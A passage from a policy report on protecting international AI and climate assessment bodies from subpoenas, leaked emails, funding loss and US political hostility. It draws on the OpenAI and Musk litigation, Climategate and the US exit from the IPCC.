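The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the subpoena to The Midas Project covered all its communications with journalists. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that the procedure was routine. Calvin of Encode, which had three full-time staff, saw it as intimidation. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he called the episode the most stressful of his career.

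No court appears to have ruled on whether these subpoenas were too broad, and the subpoenas do not appear to have made any of the nonprofits' private messages public. They mainly exposed OpenAI's own tactics. On a related matter, a judge in August 2025 blocked, for the time being, OpenAI's requests for more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and Meta's possible involvement (Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

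The nonprofits' experience is relevant to assessors because a subpoena to one party can expose emails from another. If one of the companies or civil society organisations that reviewed the International AI Safety Report has to produce its emails about AI risk, these may include emails from the report's writers.

Musk's own case produced far more documents:

- **March 2025.** Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring. She called emails about its founders' motives "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.
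- **July 2025.** A magistrate judge held Musk responsible for producing emails from his accounts at all the companies where he was a senior executive, as Mealey's' *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025) reports.
- **April 2026.** The trial began. By then, discovery had already brought out parts of OpenAI president Greg Brockman's diary and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, The Verge (2026) notes. New exhibits included a 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, laid out a plan for an AI laboratory.
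- **18 May 2026.** The jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, the question the lawyers had used the messages to argue about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people turned Altman's texts with a former colleague into memes and parody songs. In both this case and the CRU affair, a time limit prevented a ruling on the central accusation, but the messages had already hurt the people who wrote them.

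Documents from one lawsuit can also be used in another. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give parts of Brockman's diary to newspapers and authors who were suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs had learned of the diary from Musk's case.

Deletion also became an issue in the copyright case. OpenAI fought to avoid disclosing its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that the judge said the law might protect the messages but called the company's changes of position "not a good look". In July the news publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

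### What the 1946 convention protects

Members of the UN AI Panel have a legal protection that Jones and the nonprofits lacked. They are covered as experts on mission by the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 22 grants such experts "inviolability for all papers and documents" and immunity from legal process for what they say, write or do on their mission. A court in a country that has joined the convention should not order a member to hand over Panel papers. No national freedom-of-information law binds the UN itself.

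Governments do not always respect this protection. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and UN expert, faced defamation suits over his comments in a magazine. In 1999, more than two years after the first suit began in Malaysia, the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune from them.

The protection also has limits:

- It exists for the UN's benefit, not the member's. The Secretary-General must waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and the UN can give it up without harm to its interests.
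- It covers the mission only. Yoshua Bengio's papers as co-chair qualify, but those from LawZero, his university or the International AI Safety Report do not. The Microsoft and Meta employees on the Panel also have company email accounts, which a court could order their employers to search.
- It may not cover copies held by other people. A company that receives a draft from a member might have to produce it.
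- Members' terms run to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The convention expressly continues immunity for their words after that, but has no such clause for their papers.
- It does nothing against a thief, or a member who decides to leak.

Using UN accounts and storage would reduce several of these problems, because a separate section indefinitely protects all documents the UN owns or holds, wherever they are. The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent protection because it is not a UN project.

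### What to arrange before anything leaks

Each body should first decide what it will publish. Data and calculations behind the main findings could appear with the report. Review comments, the drafts they refer to, and letters from companies about the findings could follow a month or two later. Early drafts and messages between authors would stay private. A US government rule from 2000 makes a similar distinction for federally funded research. It covers the factual records needed to validate findings, but not drafts, peer reviews or communications with colleagues. Russell and colleagues wanted Britain to consider a rule like it.

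A timetable also helps officials refuse premature requests, because British law lets them withhold information that they already intended to publish when the request arrived. It saves work too. At five hours each, the requests UEA received in July 2009 would have taken one person about eight weeks to answer.

**Official channels** make these rules workable. Members of the UN AI Panel should discuss its findings only on UN accounts, and the International AI Safety Report should have accounts separate from those of its writers' employers. In Britain, the law still covers government business that officials move to a private messaging app. Such a move also makes the body look as if it has something to hide, and leaves it without a full record when it needs one.

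That record is also why **deletion** needs a strict rule. A body can delete old messages on a fixed schedule, say two years after each report, but must stop as soon as it receives a request, a complaint or notice of a lawsuit. Nobody should choose which messages to delete based on what they contain. Local Government Lawyer's *Lost and found* describes a 2012 tribunal case, again involving UEA, about whether a deleted email is really gone. Often a backup or the recipient still has it.

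Authors should also **write as if a critic will quote them**. The third example below is invented.

| As written | How a critic would read it | A version that survives quotation |
|---|---|---|
| "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline" | They faked the temperatures | "Keith's tree rings stop tracking temperature after 1960, so I've used thermometer readings from 1961. The caption must say so." |
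| "Keep them out somehow" | They censor opponents | "I think both papers are wrong, for the reasons below. If we leave them out, we should record why." |
| "Let's not upset the labs in the summary" | AI companies control the report | "The developer showed us that the 40% figure is for an old model. I'd move it to the chapter and add the date." |

The first rewrite would have protected Jones, and having to explain the join that plainly would have made anyone more likely to label the graph. Sometimes no honest wording will sound acceptable, which is a good reason to change the plan.

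Finally, each body needs **a response plan**. The IPCC working group responsible for physical science published its defence against the CRU emails on 4 December 2009, 15 days after they began to spread, as DeSmog's *IPCC Working Group 1 Responds on Stolen Emails* records. Its general support for climate scientists came too late to shape the first impression. An AI body could prepare a statement like this one and release it within hours:

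> Someone has published messages between members of the Panel. We are checking whether they are genuine and complete. We will publish the full exchange about [the disputed finding] by Thursday, with private individuals' details removed. A review editor who took no part in the exchange will say whether it affects our report.

Checking leaked messages is more important than it was in 2009, because anyone can now use AI to write convincing fakes and mix them with real messages. A complete archive would let the Panel expose the fakes. It would also supply the surrounding messages, which Russell's team largely failed to recover because the archive was so big and the police were still investigating. If the real messages reveal a fault, the Panel should admit it in its first full reply and leave complaints about the theft until later.

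### The cost to candour

People are less frank when they expect their writing to become public. A young researcher may hesitate to tell a famous colleague that a chapter is poor, and a member from an authoritarian country may not criticise its government in writing at all. In the Cambridge case, the lower tribunal thought that releasing a review editor's working papers would interfere considerably with academic freedom. Some experts may refuse to serve. Jones wrote in 2008 that Brian Hoskins, a leading British meteorologist, seemed to have withdrawn from a senior IPCC nomination to avoid dealing with information requests, although this account is second-hand.

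Publishing the formal comments partly solves the problem, because it leaves less to leak. If readers can already see which company asked for a change and what the authors replied, a stolen copy of the exchange reveals little new. The 2012 leak partly supports this. Rawls's claim failed as soon as somebody checked it against the draft, but it still made headlines around the world.

Openness about comments does not help with insults, gossip or half-formed ideas, which made up much of what embarrassed CRU. Authors need a private way to try out ideas that may be wrong, and conversation is better for that than email. It is acceptable to phone a colleague and say that a paper is rubbish, but if the call settles what the report will say, one of them should record the decision and the scientific reason for it in a form the body would be willing to publish.

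## Keeping an assessment going under political hostility

Careful sourcing, review and correction can satisfy critics who want a better report, but not a government that wants no report. The United States has moved towards that position on climate and AI. In January 2026 it ordered its agencies to withdraw from the IPCC, to which it had given far more money than any other country. In February it was not on the list of countries backing the second *International AI Safety Report*, and it voted against the appointment of the UN AI Panel.

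### How American politicians used the 2010 crises

On 19 February 2011, the US House of Representatives voted 244 to 179 to end American funding for the IPCC. The vote was mostly along party lines, according to a critical account on the Government Accountability Project's website. Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Missouri Republican who proposed the ban, accused the IPCC of "corrupt findings", according to St. Louis Beacon's *Storm of controversy follows Luetkemeyer's climate-change measure* (2011), and also cited the CRU emails. The funding amounted to only about £1.3 million, according to Carbon Brief's *“Climategate” used by US Republicans to end IPCC funding* (2011). In April, Congress left the ban out of the final spending bill.

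The House voted six months after the InterAcademy Council's review but three months before the IPCC's member governments adopted new rules on sources, conflicts of interest and errors, so the vote alone doesn't show that reform failed to persuade anyone. Luetkemeyer's other plans are better evidence. Fox News' *House will pursue efforts to eliminate US funding for UN climate group* reports that he had already introduced a similar bill in the previous Congress. In April 2011, according to Physics Today's *Federal funds for climate panel saved, for now* (2011), his spokesperson said he might widen his bill to bar federal support for any meeting aimed at negotiating a global treaty. Reforms such as stronger review editors could not have met an objection to treaty negotiations.

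### What happened to public trust

Americans' concern about the climate fell sharply around the time of the controversies. The share who thought global warming was happening dropped from 71% in autumn 2008 to 57% in January 2010, and the share who were at least somewhat worried fell from 63% to 50%. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) found that the Climategate emails had significantly reduced both belief in warming and trust in scientists. The emails cannot explain all of the decline, because unemployment also rose from under 7% to nearly 10% over the same period and gave people more immediate worries.

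An earlier working paper, also called *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, adds that trust fell mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

The Stanford Woods Institute reported that the emails had a minimal effect on public opinion, based on a survey of 1,055 adults between 17 and 29 November 2009. But the emails began to spread only on 19 November, so some people answered before then and few can have heard much about them.

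For most of the public, the damage was temporary. By September 2012, 70% again thought warming was happening. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* found that 72% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. Those averages can hide a lasting loss among conservatives, whose votes matter a great deal to the Republican politicians who decide whether to fund the IPCC.

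### The American exit from the IPCC

President Donald Trump's first administration cut its payments to the IPCC in 2017. Other countries gave more to make up for it, and the United States later resumed paying. His second administration has gone much further:

- **February and March 2025.** American officials did not get permission to attend an IPCC meeting in China in late February, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). NASA also ended its contract for the support unit of the working group on limiting emissions. In March, after the meeting, it announced that it was abolishing the chief scientist's post held by Kate Calvin, one of the group's co-chairs. The United States had not missed a plenary since the IPCC's foundation in 1988.
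- **Rest of 2025.** The government missed a second plenary, nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, and made no contribution to the budget.
- **7 January 2026.** Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity.

The White House's order, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives no reason except that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". It lists the IPCC under "Non-United Nations Organizations", although two UN agencies founded it. In an accompanying fact sheet, quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House complained that many of the 66 promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The order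 does not mention glaciers, emails or faulty review, so the reforms of 2010 to 2012 had no bearing on it.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit explains that no government can formally resign from the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government that wants to leave just stops attending, paying and nominating authors, and it can start again whenever it likes.

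The IPCC's worst setback of 2026 came from governments that remained members. They have failed six times in nearly three years to agree when the next three main volumes should appear. Some want all three ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others oppose that timetable. The dispute spread to the budget, since a spending plan implies a timetable, and an October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on either. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has, according to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the budget talks.

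At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and again postponed talks on the AR7 timetable. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. The IPCC's press release described the outcome as encouraging. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

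### American positions on the two AI bodies

The General Assembly had created the UN AI Panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

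*UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN doing this work at all, not to how it chose the experts or would handle evidence.

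Less is known about why the United States did not support the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition's list of countries that nominated advisers omits the United States. Yoshua Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and declined to back the final version. The department did not respond when a journalist asked why. It may have disliked the content, or been following a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States also left the World Health Organization that January.

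Individual Americans are still involved in both AI bodies. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor, sit on the UN AI Panel. Nine members of the 2026 report's writing team work at American universities, by the affiliations that Bengio and colleagues list, as do seven of its 24 senior advisers. (Affiliation is not the same as nationality, and some of these people are not American.)

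The US president's own statements about AI risk changed a good deal during the autumn of 2026:

- **14 September.** Trump dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- **4 October.** He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported.
- **Early November.** "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
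- **19 November.** Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

His government does not appear to have changed its position on either AI body in that time. Even so, the statements are a reason not to rewrite an assessment to please Washington. A report that played down catastrophic risk to match the president's view in September would have seemed to conflict with his view by November.

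### Whether the AI bodies changed to suit Washington

**The report's narrower scope** has a good non-political explanation. Bengio and colleagues limited the report to emerging risks partly to leave room for the UN AI Panel, which governments had agreed in 2024 to create but which did not exist during most of the planning, from February to July 2025. They also cite extensive consultation and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier AI.

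The timing also fits a political explanation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. Two of the subjects the report dropped, bias and environmental impact, are related to diversity and climate change.

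But the writers kept chapters on manipulation and loss of control, which someone trying to please Vance would surely have cut first. Nobody has produced evidence that American officials asked for the change. If it was a concession, it failed, because they declined to back the result. The change looks like a sensible division of labour that was also politically convenient. It left a five-month gap, until the UN AI Panel's preliminary report in July covered subjects such as data-centre emissions, which The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) notes among its concerns.

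Renaming the report's British host was more of a concession. The UK government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change, although the announcement also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lawfare describes a similar change at the G7, where safety concerns have given way to messages about prosperity.

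The British institute's new name partly reflected its existing work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The name may have helped it keep its budget and its contacts in Washington, though that is hard to prove. The institute kept its part of the report's secretariat, and the report still has "Safety" in its title.

The UN AI Panel's mandate **excludes military AI**, but this was not a response to the present US government. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States had led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that also covered only the "non-military domain". The limit was needed for consensus, because military powers were unlikely to accept a UN panel that inspected their weapons. It also left autonomous weapons to the separate talks the UN was already holding.

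Excluding military uses from the Panel's work leaves an important gap, because armed forces and businesses increasingly use the same models. The Panel can assess how criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, but not how an army uses the same system to choose targets. Governments that read only the Panel's reports will have an incomplete picture of why countries are racing to build more capable AI.

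None of these changes won American support. An assessment body can reasonably change its scope or name for reasons it would defend to any government, but it should publish those reasons when it makes the change. It should not change a finding to bring an absent government back.

### Testing the protections

Both AI bodies have some protection against political shocks, though neither seems to have published a plan for one.

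| Shock | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A host withdraws its secretariat | The UK employs nine of the 14 staff; Mila, in Montreal, employs five | A UN office coordinates; two other UN bodies supply staff |
| A major funder stops paying | Severe if it is the UK, which commissioned the report | Four known donors; amounts unpublished |
| One government rejects the findings | It has no vote on the text | It has no vote on the text |
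| A government puts pressure on its experts | About 30 writers, many at American universities | 40 members, at most two from any country |
| AI companies stop cooperating | Loses review by the main developers | Loses access it might have negotiated |

Having more than one host can help an assessment continue when one withdraws. The closest case is NASA's decision to end its contract with the IPCC. Americans made up nine of the ten people in the support unit, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. Officials quoted in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* expected delays. But working groups usually divide their support between the home countries of their two co-chairs, and Calvin's fellow co-chair is from Malaysia. That October, the IPCC (2025) listed Malaysia among twelve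 governments supporting such units. Authors from all three working groups met as planned in December.

The *International AI Safety Report* could probably survive a British withdrawal too, though with more difficulty. If a new government in London closed its part of the secretariat in October, four months before an edition was due, the report would lose almost two-thirds of its secretariat staff and its address for enquiries. Most of the writers could carry on, because they work for many organisations. The Crown owns the 2026 edition, but its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text. Mila's five staff could perhaps bring out a shorter edition a few months late.

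Mila could take over much more easily if it already held copies of the drafts, the review log and the contact lists, and had a written agreement allowing it to do so. A reserve would pay for the transition. If each of the 14 staff cost $120,000 a year, which is only a guess, six months of staffing would cost $840,000.

Having two hosts is less useful if both are vulnerable to the same pressure. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries and their negotiators with tariffs and the loss of visas if they supported a plan to cut shipping emissions, and that governments then delayed the plan. Britain and Canada both depend heavily on trade with the United States. A third host, perhaps in Singapore or India, would spread the risk a little.

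The UN AI Panel has a similar weakness, because its first full report goes to a meeting in New York in May 2027, and the US government issues the visas. Its members already meet mostly online, according to Tony Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article, so they could finish the report without travelling. They could also plan a second launch in Geneva. African countries had trouble with the IPCC's online meeting, so the panel has reason to check in advance that every member can take part remotely.

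An international AI assessment would be less vulnerable to losing a funder if it had several and limited each one's share. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, which is more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the EU. If a funder that pays 30% leaves, the others must pay 43% more to fill the gap (0.30 ÷ 0.70). With a limit of 15% per funder, they would have to pay at most 18% more.

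Other governments filled the gap in 2017, but have struggled to do so since. The IPCC warned in October 2025 that contributions were falling at an accelerating rate. By March 2026 its trust fund was spending more than it received, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The fund pays for scientists from developing countries to attend meetings. Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific* points out that their participation shrinks first when money runs short, and argues for predictable, treaty-style funding. If the same happened to the UN AI Panel, it would lose the broad membership that helped it win 117 votes.

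Capping each donor's share of funding would make the AI bodies less dependent on any one donor, but they might have to refuse money they need. A good compromise is to accept a large grant only if the donor pays several years in advance, which also makes it harder for the donor to use the next payment as leverage.

The General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel's members to fixed terms that run until February 2029, and no single government can remove them. The Assembly could outvote the United States because it doesn't need consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* is more exposed, since its mandate comes from a summit declaration and depends on governments' continued support. The IPCC has had a permanent mandate since 1988, yet a few governments nearly stopped its work in 2026 by withholding agreement on one year's budget. The AI bodies should therefore avoid giving governments a yearly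 decision that any one of them can block.

Overlapping bodies can cover for each other only where they do the same work. If the *International AI Safety Report* ended, the UN AI Panel could still write about loss of control. But if the Panel collapsed, the report would not be covering AI's environmental impact, which it dropped to avoid duplication. Each body could have one or two people follow the subjects it has left to the other. A campaign against Bengio would also damage both bodies, because he has a role at each. A deputy at each body with no role at the other would reduce that risk.

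Having more bodies can also cause confusion. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* counts several overlapping forums on AI within about six weeks in 2026, while China was building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. If Washington and Beijing each came to rely on a friendly forum's assessment, they would share less evidence even as the number of reports grew.

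**Authors from countries whose governments object** have helped the IPCC considerably. The US government nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, but 55 of the assessment's authors work at American institutions, because scientists used other channels. Several philanthropies and a new alliance of universities help with their travel. In Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*, one of these scientists said he would pay for himself if necessary.

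These authors supply expertise and make it harder to dismiss a report as a foreign attack on American interests, but they cannot replace their government's money or attention. They are also vulnerable at home, as Calvin found, and university researchers may fear for their federal grants. Palmer has less to fear because she is retired. Both AI bodies would be wise to include several people like her, and to have a substitute ready for anyone whose employer orders them to stop.

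The AI companies' cooperation is the hardest part of the assessment to protect. American satellites and laboratories matter a great deal to climate science, but researchers elsewhere have their own instruments. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and they reviewed the 2026 report even though their government did not support it. If the government discouraged them from helping, the writers would have to rely on published documents, openly released models and whatever information other governments could obtain. A second host or a reserve fund would not replace the companies' help.

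### Critics whom better procedure can persuade

A practical way to sort critics is by what change would satisfy them. Several governments indicated this during the February 2026 debate on the UN AI Panel. Ukraine, for example, abstained because it had doubts about the Russian nominee, citing his links to Russian state institutions and his role at a state-owned bank. Published declarations of interest and clear recusal rules would address much of that complaint. Ukraine also joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, so winning its support seems quite feasible.

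The United Kingdom asked members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The Panel can do all of this itself. China wanted more attention to helping countries build AI capacity, which became the subject of the Panel's second brief in November.

Lovelace's main objection is different, because the Panel cannot stop being part of the UN. It can, however, correct the idea that it has regulatory power with a short reply: "The Panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules for any country or company." Members should publish that once and refer people to it afterwards, rather than spend a page of each report defending the Panel's existence.

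Some people in a hostile government are still worth reaching. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 report even though their government later declined to back it. Clayton's task force will need a source of evidence, and a president who worries about falling behind China might want to know which safeguards slow developers down and which don't. Staff in Congress, state governments and the courts also read assessments, and their views may differ from the president's.

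The best example of how procedure helped the IPCC is a court case. After the 2010 controversies, several states and industry groups asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which relied partly on IPCC reports. The agency examined each alleged error and refused. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld that decision. The judges noted that the IPCC's published procedures allowed it to use some sources that had not been peer reviewed. Only two of the alleged errors seemed to them to be real, and the agency had relied on neither.

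The petitioners probably still distrusted the IPCC, but the judges could check the complaint against written rules and a public record. The protection lasted for more than a decade, until the Trump administration proposed repealing the finding in 2025.

Scientific evidence may win over more onlookers than procedure does. Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors for *A Model at its Limits*, who recalled fierce attacks from sceptics in the early years. By the 2014 assessment, the accumulated evidence had left little room for outright denial in debates around the IPCC. The interviewees were a small group, mostly senior men from richer countries, who might be expected to think well of their own work. Their account also concerns the scientific argument, and the IPCC's largest funder left after that argument was largely settled.

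Governments that leave an organisation sometimes come back. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s, returned in the 2000s, left again, rejoined in 2023 and has since announced another departure. The AI bodies should make it easy to return. The *International AI Safety Report* could keep a place for an American on its Expert Advisory Panel and continue sending drafts to the Commerce Department. The UN AI Panel could offer American officials the same briefings as everyone else. If they find a mistake, the correction should credit them by name.
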